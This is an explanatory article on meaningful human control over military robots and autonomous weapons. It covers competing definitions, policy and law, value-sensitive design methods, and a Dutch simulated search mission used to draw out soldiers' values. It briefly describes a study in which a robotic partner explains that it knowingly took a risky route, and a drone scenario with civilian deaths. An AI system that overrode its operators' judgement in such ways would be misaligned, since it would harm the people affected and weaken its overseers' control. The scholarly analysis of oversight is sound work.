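# Eliciting Operators' Values and Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams

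## What meaningful human control asks of a team of soldiers and machines

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, make the morally weighty decisions in military operations. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Trabucco, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, traces it to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers took it up, and engineers have since applied it to other machines, including robots and software that carry no weapon. The term still has several definitions, and there is no agreement on how much control is enough. Designers of military systems still have to decide, for each machine, what a soldier can see, what the soldier can stop, and how much time the soldier has to stop it.

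A search after an explosion in a block of flats illustrates the problem. Nobody yet knows whether the explosion was an accident or an attack, so some soldiers look for the injured while others gather intelligence on possible attackers. An unarmed robot the size of a dog, with cameras, heat sensors and a microphone, goes into a house ahead of the soldiers and passes out of their sight. If it reaches a bedroom with people in it, entering and recording would invade their privacy, but turning back might mean the soldiers miss a casualty or the makings of a second bomb. A quick sweep would also cover more houses, while a careful one would overlook less. If the robot follows a threshold its programmers left in the software, no one on the mission has decided how to treat the people in that bedroom. This example follows a scenario in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine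 Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation.

### The terms

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that share a task over a period of time. This definition excludes much existing equipment. The armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of September 2001 did nothing without an explicit instruction from a remote pilot, so van Diggelen and colleagues class them as tools. Those drones raised many ethical questions, but it was clear who made the decisions. This is less clear when a machine acts between instructions. Armed forces want such machines because walls or jamming can cut the radio link, some attacks arrive faster than a person can steer a response, and a swarm may contain more machines than there are people to fly them. Here, "operator" means any service member who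 directs, supervises or works beside the machine, including the commander who sets its task.

A moral decision is one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. This definition is deliberately broad. It includes decisions to hold back or to pass the choice to someone else, as well as decisions whose effects appear only later. For example, software that labels radar contacts as friendly or hostile does not fire weapons itself, but its labels may lead an officer further down the chain to open fire.

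The remaining terms describe how an opinion is turned into the design of a piece of equipment. A value is something a person or group considers important, such as privacy in the house. A norm is a rule of conduct for a given setting, for instance that soldiers do not record people in their bedrooms unless they have grounds to suspect danger. A design requirement is precise enough for someone to check. For example, the robot might have to stop at the bedroom door, send the operator one heat image, and stay outside until the operator answers. Reasonable people could accept the value and the norm but reject that requirement, because a casualty could die if the robot waits at every door.

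### Three accounts of control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation and to change its behaviour when those reasons change. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine directly. By "system" they mean the machine together with the people and institutions around it.

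Lawyers writing about targeting tend to start from the commander instead. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, integrates earlier proposals into a framework with five main elements:

- awareness, meaning knowledge of the weapon and of the place where it will operate;
- weaponeering, the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target and a desired effect;
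- context control, or limits on where, when and under what conditions the weapon operates;
- prediction of what the weapon will do;
- accountability for the result.

The elements build on one another. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, awareness and limits together make prediction possible, and accountability depends on all of these. Poor awareness therefore weakens the other elements. Kwik lists three ways awareness fails: the controller does not understand the system, trusts it more than its accuracy warrants, or knows too little about the surroundings to intervene correctly.

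Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that people must make all moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a decision that people have already made. For example, a guided torpedo that hits its target is carrying out the decision its crew made at launch. People also need enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make these decisions. If a car switches to manual driving a moment before a crash, the driver has no real control, but the manufacturer can still blame the driver. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this arrangement the moral crumple zone.

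These accounts overlap in the case of a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A commander might send one over an empty stretch of desert for two hours to strike any air-defence radar that switches on. The munition homes in on the radar's signal and can detect nothing else. This can count as meaningful human control under all three accounts, because the planners chose a place where no reason against a strike was likely to arise, the commander knows the weapon and can predict its behaviour, and the munition carries out a person's order.

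Now a family of herders camps beside the radar in the second hour. On the tracking condition, control has failed, because there is now a strong reason not to strike and nothing in the system can register it. On Kwik's account, the fault arose earlier, in limits that no longer fit the place and a prediction that has gone wrong, though the commander may still be fully accountable. On the Dutch definition, the munition has still decided nothing, but the commander doesn't know about the herders and so cannot make the decision the new situation requires. All three accounts identify a problem, but they suggest different engineering repairs: a sensor that can detect people, a shorter patrol over a smaller area, or a radio link that lets a person make the decision in time.

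The accounts disagree more if a manufacturer replaces the radar seeker with software trained to recognise military vehicles in camera images. Such a munition might hold off when it detects an ambulance, which the radar seeker could never do, so on the tracking condition the change could increase human control. On Kwik's chain, it probably makes prediction harder. The Dutch definition may rule the munition out, because the software now interprets what counts as a target. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum with the torpedo at one end and, further along, a naval mine that explodes at a ship's acoustic signature and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They concede that nobody can define the boundary clearly and that experts have to judge whether a machine has real freedom to interpret its orders, which is a serious weakness because the definition depends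 on that boundary.

It is still the most useful of the three for design work, mainly because the designer has to list the decisions and ask who makes each one. It also needs a requirement from the other two, that the person who decides must be answerable. Together, the three describe meaningful human control as the condition in which people make the moral decisions, have the time, information and ability to make them well, and can answer for them.

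### Whether the phrase adds anything to the law

Trabucco points out that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires every weapon and method of warfare to comply with existing rules, such as the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. If an autonomous weapon passes its legal review, there is little reason to think the law also requires human control.

Trabucco then goes through the three elements in Article 36's original report. The first was adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, which combatants already have to obtain. The second was a positive action by a person to start each attack. This would be a new requirement, but it would sacrifice the speed for which armed forces buy autonomous weapons. The third was accountability, which Trabucco considers vital but separate, because it applies after an attack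 and does not affect how the machine behaves.

This argument is strong as a point about legal obligation. Some advocates answer that autonomous weapons inherently cannot comply with the rule of distinction, so the law does require human control. That answer depends on a forecast about technology, and it weakens as recognition software improves.

The better reply is that engineers cannot work out from the law what to build. Trabucco's own essay supports this. A display can report a 95 percent probability that a target is hostile, or it can stress the 5 percent probability that it is not. The two are arithmetically the same and the same legal rules apply to the attack, but operators may well respond differently, so somebody has to choose what the screen shows. The essay opens with an imagined drone that asks for permission to strike with fifteen seconds to spare. The operator is still deliberating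 when three seconds remain. With one second left the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. Someone had to choose, long before the flight, what the drone would do if no answer arrived. Trabucco concludes that human control has to enter during development and operational planning as well as at the moment of attack. The objection is therefore more a reason to spell out the idea of meaningful human control than to drop it.

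Soldiers can also face choices that the law does little to settle. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who served in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the soldiers did not know whether families were inside. They could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Distinction and proportionality (the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive against the military gain) applied to all three options but gave the soldiers little help in choosing among them.

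### What official texts require

The main US policy on the subject, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapon designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process. According to Breaking Defense, it imposed no major new limits on development.

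That wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Anyone who writes requirements against the 2023 text should check for a later edition. The memorandum also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

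Part of the argument over the update is about what the directive covers. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once a person has activated it. CSIS, a Washington research centre, wants the definition to include the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Tan (2026) argues for a smaller change in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but grants that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. International forums also have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

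The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* sets out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. NATO's 2021 artificial intelligence strategy has a similar list that includes lawfulness, traceability and governability. Governability includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

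No treaty fills the gap. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement extends the discussions by two years but does not commit governments to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the conference did not agree to do so. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an outcome.

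### Why designers ask operators

It would be difficult to build the house-search robot from these texts. The American directive concerns weapon systems, and the robot is unarmed. Even for weapons, the directive sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" judgment, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it lacks testing protocols specific to AI. The British and NATO principles cover the robot, but a designer could satisfy "understanding" with a live video feed, a map or a two-hour briefing, and the principles offer no basis for choosing among them.

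Longer official texts would only partly fix this, because control depends on the people, the machine and the setting together. The same robot with the same screen may be under good control in an empty warehouse and under none in an occupied flat where the radio has failed. Someone has to describe the setting, and operators know a great deal about it, including how much a person on foot and under threat can read, how many requests for approval that person can answer, and which surprises are routine. They also have views on what matters. Soldiers in a Dutch study used throughout the steps below named trust, knowledge, agency, training and accountability. Operators' answers should not decide the matter alone, because the people in the bedroom also have a stake in the search. Van Diggelen and colleagues would bring in ethicists and representatives of civilians alongside military personnel.

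The usual method for designing a machine around such answers is value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onward. Designers study the values of the people a technology affects and build those values in from the start, using three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they work out who the technology affects, directly or indirectly, and what the relevant values mean. For the robot, they would ask whether a heat image of a sleeping person invades privacy in the way a photograph does. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how people understand those values and what they do when two of them conflict. In the technical investigation, they examine how the machine's features help or hinder a value and look for designs that serve it better. Designers move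 back and forth between the three because a prototype often reveals a conflict that nobody mentioned in an interview.

Applied to a military team, the work runs roughly in this order:

1. Choose whom to ask, and settle which machine and which mission the questions concern.
2. Draw out people's values through a simulated mission and workshop, individual interviews or a survey.
3. Rank the values and settle the conflicts between them.
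4. Turn the values into norms, and the norms into requirements that someone can check.
5. Divide the moral decisions between people and machines, including which ones people make beforehand (prior control) and which they make as events unfold (real-time control).
6. Test whether operators have control in practice.
7. Maintain that control through training, deployment and review, and return to the earlier steps when the machine or the mission changes.

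## Choosing whom to ask, and about which machine and mission

A design team has to choose the people to ask, the machine and the mission together, because a change to one affects the other two. If a ministry decides to arm the house-search robot, the team needs a weapons lawyer and has a much stronger reason to hear from people who live on the street. If the robot moves from a town to a minefield in open country, the team has less need to hear from residents and more need to hear from mine-clearance engineers. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) repeats the usual value-sensitive design advice to start from a value, a technology or a context of use, list the people involved, and write down the benefits and harms for each group. Revisiting the list of people after each change matters more than where the team starts.

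### The people

Value-sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, whose lives it affects. Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch army, applied the distinction to autonomous weapons. The direct stakeholders were the armed services, the defence ministry and the government. The indirect ones were residents of conflict areas, the general public, engineers, campaign groups and the United Nations. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) adds lawyers, legislators, technicians and manufacturers.

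That is already too many people for a workshop, and the definition doesn't help shorten the list. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, argue that the definition is both too wide and too narrow. Their test case is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison counts as a stakeholder, because harsher predictions mean more prisoners and more income. A legislator who never uses the software and isn't personally affected by it does not count, despite having been elected to decide such matters.

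Both problems carry over to weapons. A manufacturer's shareholders count as stakeholders because they gain from every sale, while the military lawyer who reviews the weapon may not count, because the lawyer may neither use it nor suffer from it. Ajmani and colleagues borrow a remedy from management research, which sorts stakeholders by legitimacy (whether the organisation has a moral or contractual obligation to them), power and urgency. Legitimacy is the most useful test here. Sorting by power would put the ministry first and the residents last, roughly as happens now. The enemy fighter is an awkward case even under the legitimacy test, because armed forces owe the fighter some legal duties, such as accepting a surrender. Nobody will invite the fighter to a workshop, but someone there, probably the lawyer, should raise those duties.

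Within the armed forces, interviewing people in a range of roles matters more than interviewing a large number of people. A soldier on foot can say how many messages a person can read while moving. The commander sets the limits before the mission and answers for the result. A maintainer may know that the thermal camera drifts after a week of dust, which neither of the others would think to mention. For a thesis on autonomous weapons in the Dutch army, Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people from operational, legal and technical posts, a sensible mix for a small study.

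Civilians who bear the consequences are the hardest group to reach. They usually live in another country, and nobody may know who they are before a deployment. Researchers have consulted Australian citizens, for example, but the citizens of a country that buys a weapon rarely live where it operates. Aid workers and former residents of conflict areas are imperfect substitutes, but consulting them is much better than leaving these civilians unrepresented.

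*An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) cites a study of Australian officer cadets who rated reducing harm to civilians and reducing harm to service personnel almost equally. But people who share a concern can still interpret an event differently. Verdiesen imagines an armed drone guarding a food convoy near a refugee camp. It detects a fast car carrying four people and what look like large weapons, identifies the driver as a known insurgent, and destroys the car. Soldiers in the convoy would probably see the strike as protection. Residents related to the dead would ask about human life and accountability, and aid organisations might want an outside investigation. These possible differences are a reason to ask each group directly, since Verdiesen inferred the reactions and did not test them.

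Nationality matters too. The 2021 study surveyed 48 scholars and policymakers, mostly in the Asia-Pacific, about an autonomous system that malfunctions and attacks a civilian vehicle. About two-thirds of the Indonesian and Singaporean respondents placed the commander who ordered its use among the three most responsible parties. No Australian respondent ranked the commander first. The sample included only ten Australians, so the percentages are uncertain, but a team designing for export or for a coalition shouldn't assume that one army's view of accountability will suit another.

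### The machine

People can't say much about a robot that hasn't been described to them. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest describing what the machine senses, how it interprets what it senses, how it plans, which goals it pursues, and how it learns over time. Learning needs particular care because, if the machine will keep changing after delivery, an operator who calls it trustworthy is judging a version that may not exist a year later.

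Researchers have to choose when the machine they ask about would enter service. Operators can judge a machine due next year quite concretely, but the manufacturer has probably already settled the design of its sensors and screen. The design of a machine twenty years away can still change completely, but operators have little to judge. For their search-and-rescue scenario, van Diggelen and colleagues chose a robot about eight years ahead that would work without continuous supervision but handle surprises less well than people do. Listing the machine's abilities is more useful than giving a date, since two soldiers can imagine very different robots for the same year.

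The robot in the scenario was unarmed because the Dutch defence ministry did not envisage armed ones. This kept the scenario realistic for participants but limits the conclusions their answers can support. A soldier who accepts a robot searching a bedroom may not accept one that can shoot there. Unarmed robots can also be controversial. Critics of a similar police robot feared that someone would arm it later and that police would use it mostly against already disadvantaged groups.

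In a review of value-sensitive design for autonomous weapons, Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) warns that if a team excludes uses that don't meet its definition of an autonomous system, it also excludes the people involved in those uses. Teams can avoid much of this problem by describing what the machine does. Heijnen and colleagues, for example, describe an imagined system of rapid-fire guns at the gate of a base in a city. Attackers have been driving cars full of explosives, disguised as ordinary traffic, at the gate, and guards have too little time to respond. Once a guard has given the order, the guns can fire automatically inside a fixed zone. It is clear from this description that the system concerns the guards, the staff who walk through the zone and the drivers who pass the gate, whether or not it is called autonomous.

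### The mission

*Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) classifies missions by five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation and three phases of conflict, from peace through a "grey zone" to high-intensity war. This gives 75 contexts, and the time available to act can differ greatly between them. An underwater vehicle avoiding a mine may have to act at once on noisy data, while satellite operators often have hours or days to avoid a collision. Transparency means a readable warning in the case of the underwater vehicle and a detailed audit in the case of the satellite.

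No team will run a workshop for each of the grid's 75 boxes, and Meerveld and Lindelauf acknowledge that real missions fit more than one box. The grid is mainly useful for showing what a study has left out. For example, a team that has asked about a robot only in peacetime rescue on land has no evidence about the same robot in high-intensity war.

Context analysis then fills in the chosen mission. Working with people who know the job, the team asks who makes each moral decision, when, with what information and under what time pressure. For the guns at the gate, an illustrative analysis might look like this:

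| Decision | Who decides | When | Information | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the force may use such guns at all | Ministry, with legal advice | Before purchase | Test results, intended uses | Months |
| Where the firing zone lies and when guards may use it | Base commander | Before the shift | Past attacks, street layout, staff routes | Days |
| Whether this car is attacking | Gate guard | As the car approaches | Its speed and the camera picture | Seconds |

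The guard has the latest information but almost no time to use it, while the commander has time but has to guess what traffic will look like. A team that interviewed only guards would hear a lot about the screen and perhaps nothing about where the zone is, even though its position may matter more to a passing driver.

Real chains are longer. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides decisions on the use of force into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. Boshuijzen-van Burken describes a similar finding, that F-16 pilots rely on other people to have checked the target, on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the weapon, and on the weapon to steer itself.

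The scenario needs a normal course, in which everything works, and several what-if branches. At the gate, a driver might accelerate because a passenger is bleeding. A cook might step into the firing zone just after the guard gives the order. The camera feed might freeze. Unlike most normal runs, each branch makes people choose between things they value, such as the safety of the base and the life of a stranger.

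The team should write these branches in advance and fix the facts in each, so that participants can't escape a hard choice by inventing a convenient fact, such as a second guard who can see the driver. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), an account of a pilot workshop on governing AI, reports that defined roles and detailed assumptions reduced unproductive "what if" debates. This was the organisers' impression of one exercise, but the advice is easy to follow.

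Wording can also give away the expected answer. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) removed references to moral values from its scenarios before showing them to participants. Even without such references, a scenario can mean different things to different groups. Boshuijzen-van Burken criticises an earlier survey of Dutch soldiers and civilians that used a fast car approaching from behind a mountain range. Soldiers who had served abroad might feel danger immediately, while most Dutch civilians would picture something remote. Differences in their answers could then reflect familiarity with the scene more than values. Testing the scenario on a few people from each group would reveal some of these differences in interpretation.

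### What the law settles first

Operators' preferences cannot settle legal questions. If every operator in a study preferred a faster machine that could not distinguish civilians from combatants, the law of armed conflict would still prohibit attacks that ignore the distinction. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, after which the British organisation is named, also requires states that have joined the Protocol to check the legality of a new weapon when they develop or acquire it. In the gate example, Heijnen and colleagues place the weapon review before the guns enter service and use its findings to set requirements for the operator's screen and for the guns' response to a fault.

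Policy narrows the choices further. British rules from November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles require clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Operators can advise on how to meet such rules but can't waive them.

The Martens clause, a part of the laws of war that dates from 1899, gives a reason to consult the public. It protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Some writers argue that public opposition already makes fully autonomous weapons contrary to the clause. That reading is contested, and an opinion survey can't settle it, but consulting only soldiers is a weak basis for claims about public conscience.

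Boshuijzen-van Burken treats the law as a minimum. Even a lawful weapon has a threshold at which its software labels something a target, and lowering that threshold makes it label more attackers and more bystanders as targets. Operators' and civilians' views are useful for choices like this, where the law allows a range of options.

### Objections to the method

The most basic objection is that people can value the wrong things. Soldiers might all prefer a robot that never interrupts them, but that would not show that it never should. The philosopher Manders-Huits, quoted in *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), complained that value-sensitive design cannot separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* adds that the method offers no justification for trading one value against another. A majority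 of those consulted could therefore impose serious harm on a minority, and civilians are nearly always the minority in a military workshop.

The usual reply is to pair the method with an explicit ethical theory. Someone still has to choose the theory, but critics can at least see the choice and challenge it. *Ethics and Values in Design* describes a more practical suggestion, which is to give one member of the design team the job of arguing for values even when they conflict with what others want. In military work, that person would need enough standing to contradict senior officers.

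Another objection is that ready-made lists can miss values that matter to operators. Verdiesen reproduces a standard list of thirteen values, including courtesy and calmness. Some of the values that the Dutch soldiers named are on it, such as privacy, trust and accountability. The soldiers also named agency, which is close to the list's autonomy, and knowledge and training, which have no obvious counterpart there. They might never have raised knowledge or training if they had simply ticked boxes. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* describes the same danger in medicine, where researchers can settle on the key values before they understand local practice. The objection holds for lists that come first, but *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) presents the list as something to consider alongside what stakeholders say for themselves.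 A team can ask an open question, record the answers, and only then show the list to see whether anyone forgot something.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that classification may keep outsiders away from technical details and reduce discussion to abstractions. These details matter because many value choices end up in the sensors, thresholds and tolerance for error. The proposed remedies are to discuss a hypothetical machine, or to hold separate sessions so that classified information does not pass between groups. Both help, but a hypothetical machine may lack the feature that residents would have objected to, and people in separate sessions do not have to answer one another's objections. Someone with clearance should at least check afterwards that the real machine resembles the one the civilians discussed.

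The last objection is that consultation can make a bad weapon look respectable. Boshuijzen-van Burken discusses proposals to use value-sensitive design partly to raise public acceptance of lethal autonomous weapons, and points out that one of them would consult mainly military stakeholders. Heijnen and colleagues recognise that participants may fear co-optation. A campaign group that attends only a couple of meetings could have its name used to promote the weapon.

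Van Diggelen and colleagues answer that for some systems no context of use may be morally acceptable, and that the right result is then a ban. A team whose customer is a defence ministry will find that result hard to deliver. The answer is only convincing if the team writes down, before the first session, what finding would stop the project and who has the authority to stop it. The team should also publish whom it invited and who refused. Campaigners have good reason to stay away without such a commitment.

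### Rank and consent

Researchers usually have to reach soldiers through their superiors. The 2021 Asia-Pacific study describes military personnel as extremely difficult to get permission to interview, which is partly why it surveyed scholars and policymakers instead. A commander who grants permission may also pick the participants, and a private may take a sergeant's request to volunteer as an order.

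Rank may also affect what participants say during the workshop. A superior can influence a subordinate's duties and promotion, so a corporal has little to gain from saying that the captain's favourite system is useless, or that the squad ignores its alarms. Subordinates may also defer out of habit or loyalty. There is little direct evidence on how much rank distorts workshops of this kind, but the incentives are clear enough to justify planning for them.

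Separate sessions for different ranks let junior people speak without their superiors in the room. They also prevent commanders from hearing objections, so the team should present the junior group's points in the senior session without names. If a mixed session is unavoidable, people can write before they talk. Participants in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* each put their answers on virtual notes before the group discussion. They were not soldiers, but the procedure at least records a junior person's view before a senior person has spoken.

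Anonymity is hard to protect in a small unit. If a squad has one medic, a remark about triage identifies the speaker even without a name. The study team may have to merge roles, paraphrase remarks or leave some out. Participants can speak more safely to an outside facilitator who has no say over their careers, but one who knows nothing about military work will miss much of what they mean. A former soldier from another service might be a good compromise.

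For consent to be meaningful, the researchers should invite people directly, let them decline or leave without telling their commander, and explain who will see the notes. They also need to say beforehand what they cannot keep confidential, because a participant may describe a possible crime that the facilitator may have a duty to report.

### How many people to ask

A small group can miss a value even when everyone speaks freely. Suppose 20% of operators hold a certain value, such as protecting the privacy of people in a searched house. If a team picks eight operators at random, the probability that none of them holds it is 0.8^8, or about 17%. With twelve operators, it is 0.8^12, or about 7%.

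Those odds seem tolerable for one value, but researchers are looking for several. If five values are each held by 20% of operators, independently of one another, a group of eight has only about a 40% chance of including at least one holder of each value. A group of twelve has about a 70% chance.

Real samples are more likely to miss a value than random ones. If only medics hold that value and the unit sends none, the study will miss it however many riflemen attend. Volunteers may also like robots more than colleagues who don't volunteer.

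The participants are also not independent, because soldiers from one squad have trained together and talked about the same equipment. In the extreme case where eight soldiers come from two squads and everyone in a squad thinks alike, the team has sampled only two opinions, and the chance of missing the value rises to 0.8^2, or 64%. Silence also makes a miss more likely. If rank or embarrassment keeps half of those who hold the value from mentioning it, only 10% of operators would voice it, and a random group of eight would miss it about 43% of the time.

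Adding a medic, a maintainer and two people from another unit does more good than adding four more soldiers from the same platoon. Van Diggelen and colleagues worked with eight soldiers, which is enough to discover values worth designing for but too few to conclude that a value nobody mentioned is unimportant.

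## Eliciting values in a simulated mission and a workshop

Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk through a search-and-rescue mission in virtual reality, then asked them about values in a workshop a week later. They used a simulation because soldiers have no experience with robots that don't exist yet, and a written description only partly makes up for that. The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and as a book chapter in 2024.

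### The simulated mission

The mission takes place in Maresland, a fictional country that suffers from violence by a separatist and terrorist group. Troops are there under a UN Security Council resolution to restore peace. After the explosion in the block of flats, separate teams handle the rescue and the covert intelligence work, each with three soldiers on foot and five robots. The robots resemble Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged machine. They find their own way around, recognise objects in camera images and can play recorded or live sound.

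The scenario covered five situations:

- the robot works within the soldier's sight;
- it works out of sight;
- it searches a house semi-autonomously;
- it helps with triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency;
- it loses its network connection.

The researchers gave the robots no software for moral reasoning because they wanted the moral problems to emerge. They also left open how each team would divide its tasks. Both choices suit a first session. If the robots had come with a rule about bedrooms, the soldiers would probably have discussed the rule and said less about the values at stake.

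The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town built for the study. Several said that human control mattered but that they didn't want it to add to their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robot's activities. In a team of three soldiers and five robots, if each robot asked for approval every two minutes, the soldiers would have to answer 150 requests an hour, or one each every 72 seconds. They would have to do this in a town where a second bomb might go off. The researchers responded with a requirement to limit communication and suggested that people make more of the decisions before the mission.

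The soldiers also said that they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Even when they could see a robot, they couldn't be sure that it wasn't hostile.

These complaints conflict, because a soldier who is told more about five robots has more to listen to. A later TNO experiment suggests that the conflict is manageable, at least with one robot. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people followed a four-legged robot through a military mission on a computer screen while counting barrels that might be bombs. The robot had crossed a river by a bridge in training, but during the mission it left the agreed route and headed for the riverbed. Half the participants heard short spoken updates, including one explaining that the river had dried up and the new route was faster, while the others heard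 none. Right after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale, and they did not report a higher workload.

An update takes much less effort than a request for approval, probably because it needs no answer. But the participants were mostly young people recruited through flyers and WhatsApp groups, and they stayed close to the robot throughout. The robot gave four updates in each mission, so five robots would give twenty, some of them from houses the soldier couldn't see into.

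### The value map

In the workshop, the soldiers went through the scenario again in a structured walkthrough, a step-by-step discussion of the mission and what mattered in it. The aims were to identify their values and discuss how these related to one another and which took priority. The soldiers chose the labels themselves, and the researchers drew a three-layer map from their answers.

| Layer | Values the soldiers discussed |
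|---|---|
| Mission | Justice, peace, safety and health of citizens and troops, good relationships with citizens, privacy, speed, care |
| Robot | Effectiveness, accuracy, reliability, transparency, explicability (whether the robot can explain itself) |
| Interaction between people and robots | Trust, knowledge, agency, training and learning, responsibility and accountability |

The layers show how a fault in one can affect the others, which a flat list of values would not. If the image recognition is inaccurate, soldiers have good reason not to trust the robot's report that a room is empty. They then search the room again themselves, which slows the mission that the robot was brought to speed up.

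Most of the tensions were at the mission level. When citizens' safety conflicted with the troops' own, one soldier said that troops who wanted to avoid all risk to themselves should have stayed at home. That attitude is admirable, but it leaves open how much risk is too much and whether a commander may impose it on someone else. Another soldier would always put care above speed. Always doing so is hard to defend in this scenario, because a casualty in one house could die while troops slowly search another.

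The soldiers also discussed privacy and good relationships with citizens, whose "hearts and minds" they wanted to keep. These two values often support the same decision, since a robot that films people in their bedrooms damages both. Gathering intelligence can conflict with both. However, the researchers had listed the invasion of privacy during intelligence work as a moral risk before the sessions, so the soldiers' mention of it is weaker evidence of what they would raise unprompted than their complaint about identifying friendly robots.

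At the robot level, the soldiers' comments were more practical. They expected a future robot to find victims, detect blood and measure a heart rate with its heat camera. They also noted that its cameras would sit about 70 centimetres above the ground, so it could miss people or objects that a standing person would see from 180 centimetres. They said that an unarmed robot can't arrest anyone if a search turns violent, and that an enemy who spots one knows soldiers are close behind. On a covert mission the robot would have to move silently, and the researchers doubted that such robots would be able to do this within eight years.

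These remarks matter morally, even though none of them mentions a moral value. For example, a camera at knee height affects which casualties the team finds. Designers who kept only the abstract words from their workshop would lose this information.

### What the soldiers meant by the five values

The five values used in the rest of the design work all come from the interaction layer. When the soldiers spoke of "knowledge" and "agency", they were largely talking about the robot. Knowledge meant mainly its understanding of the situation, and agency meant its "professional discretion", or room to use judgement in its work. A designer who saw only the labels would probably think they described a well-informed soldier who is free to act, and might build an excellent screen for the soldier but a robot that stops at every unexpected obstacle.

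The wish for a robot with discretion is hard to reconcile with van Diggelen and colleagues' own definition of control, under which machines make no moral decisions. Still, the soldiers wanted robots in an auxiliary role, with people responsible, and they considered human perception and judgement critical in triage. They also pointed out that missions seldom go to plan. The researchers concluded that a robot should be able to work out when and how to carry out instructions given beforehand.

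That compromise is hard to apply, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose a robot is allowed to choose its own route through a house where two people lie injured in different rooms. If it reaches one of them first and calls a medic, its choice of route may also have decided who gets treated first.

Armies have long had to decide how much discretion to give human subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that meaningful human control has limits as a concept for military work with robots, and proposes replacing it with "meaningful human command". The soldiers' term "professional discretion" fits this proposal fairly well, although it is unclear how far a robot can take on the obligations that discretion carries for a human professional.

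Discretion can also reduce trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated military mission in which a human or robotic partner led the way and warned of danger. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the incident as an error restored people's belief in the partner's ability, its goodwill towards them and its principles, whereas explaining it as a choice restored only their belief in its ability. The results were similar for human and robotic partners. The soldier who always put care above speed might well forgive a robot for missing a bomb but refuse to work with one that had knowingly risked hitting one to save time.

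For the soldiers, trust was a condition of control. They said they would act on a robot's advice only if they had profound trust in its technical functioning. They had serious advice in mind, such as that one person needs a doctor at once and another is probably a terrorist. They expected trust to grow slowly, as robots improved and people got used to them, and to be easy to lose, citing a Dutch saying that trust "comes on foot but goes on horseback". This is broadly consistent with the research literature. *Trust repair in human-agent teams* starts from the finding that repairing damaged trust is harder than building new trust.

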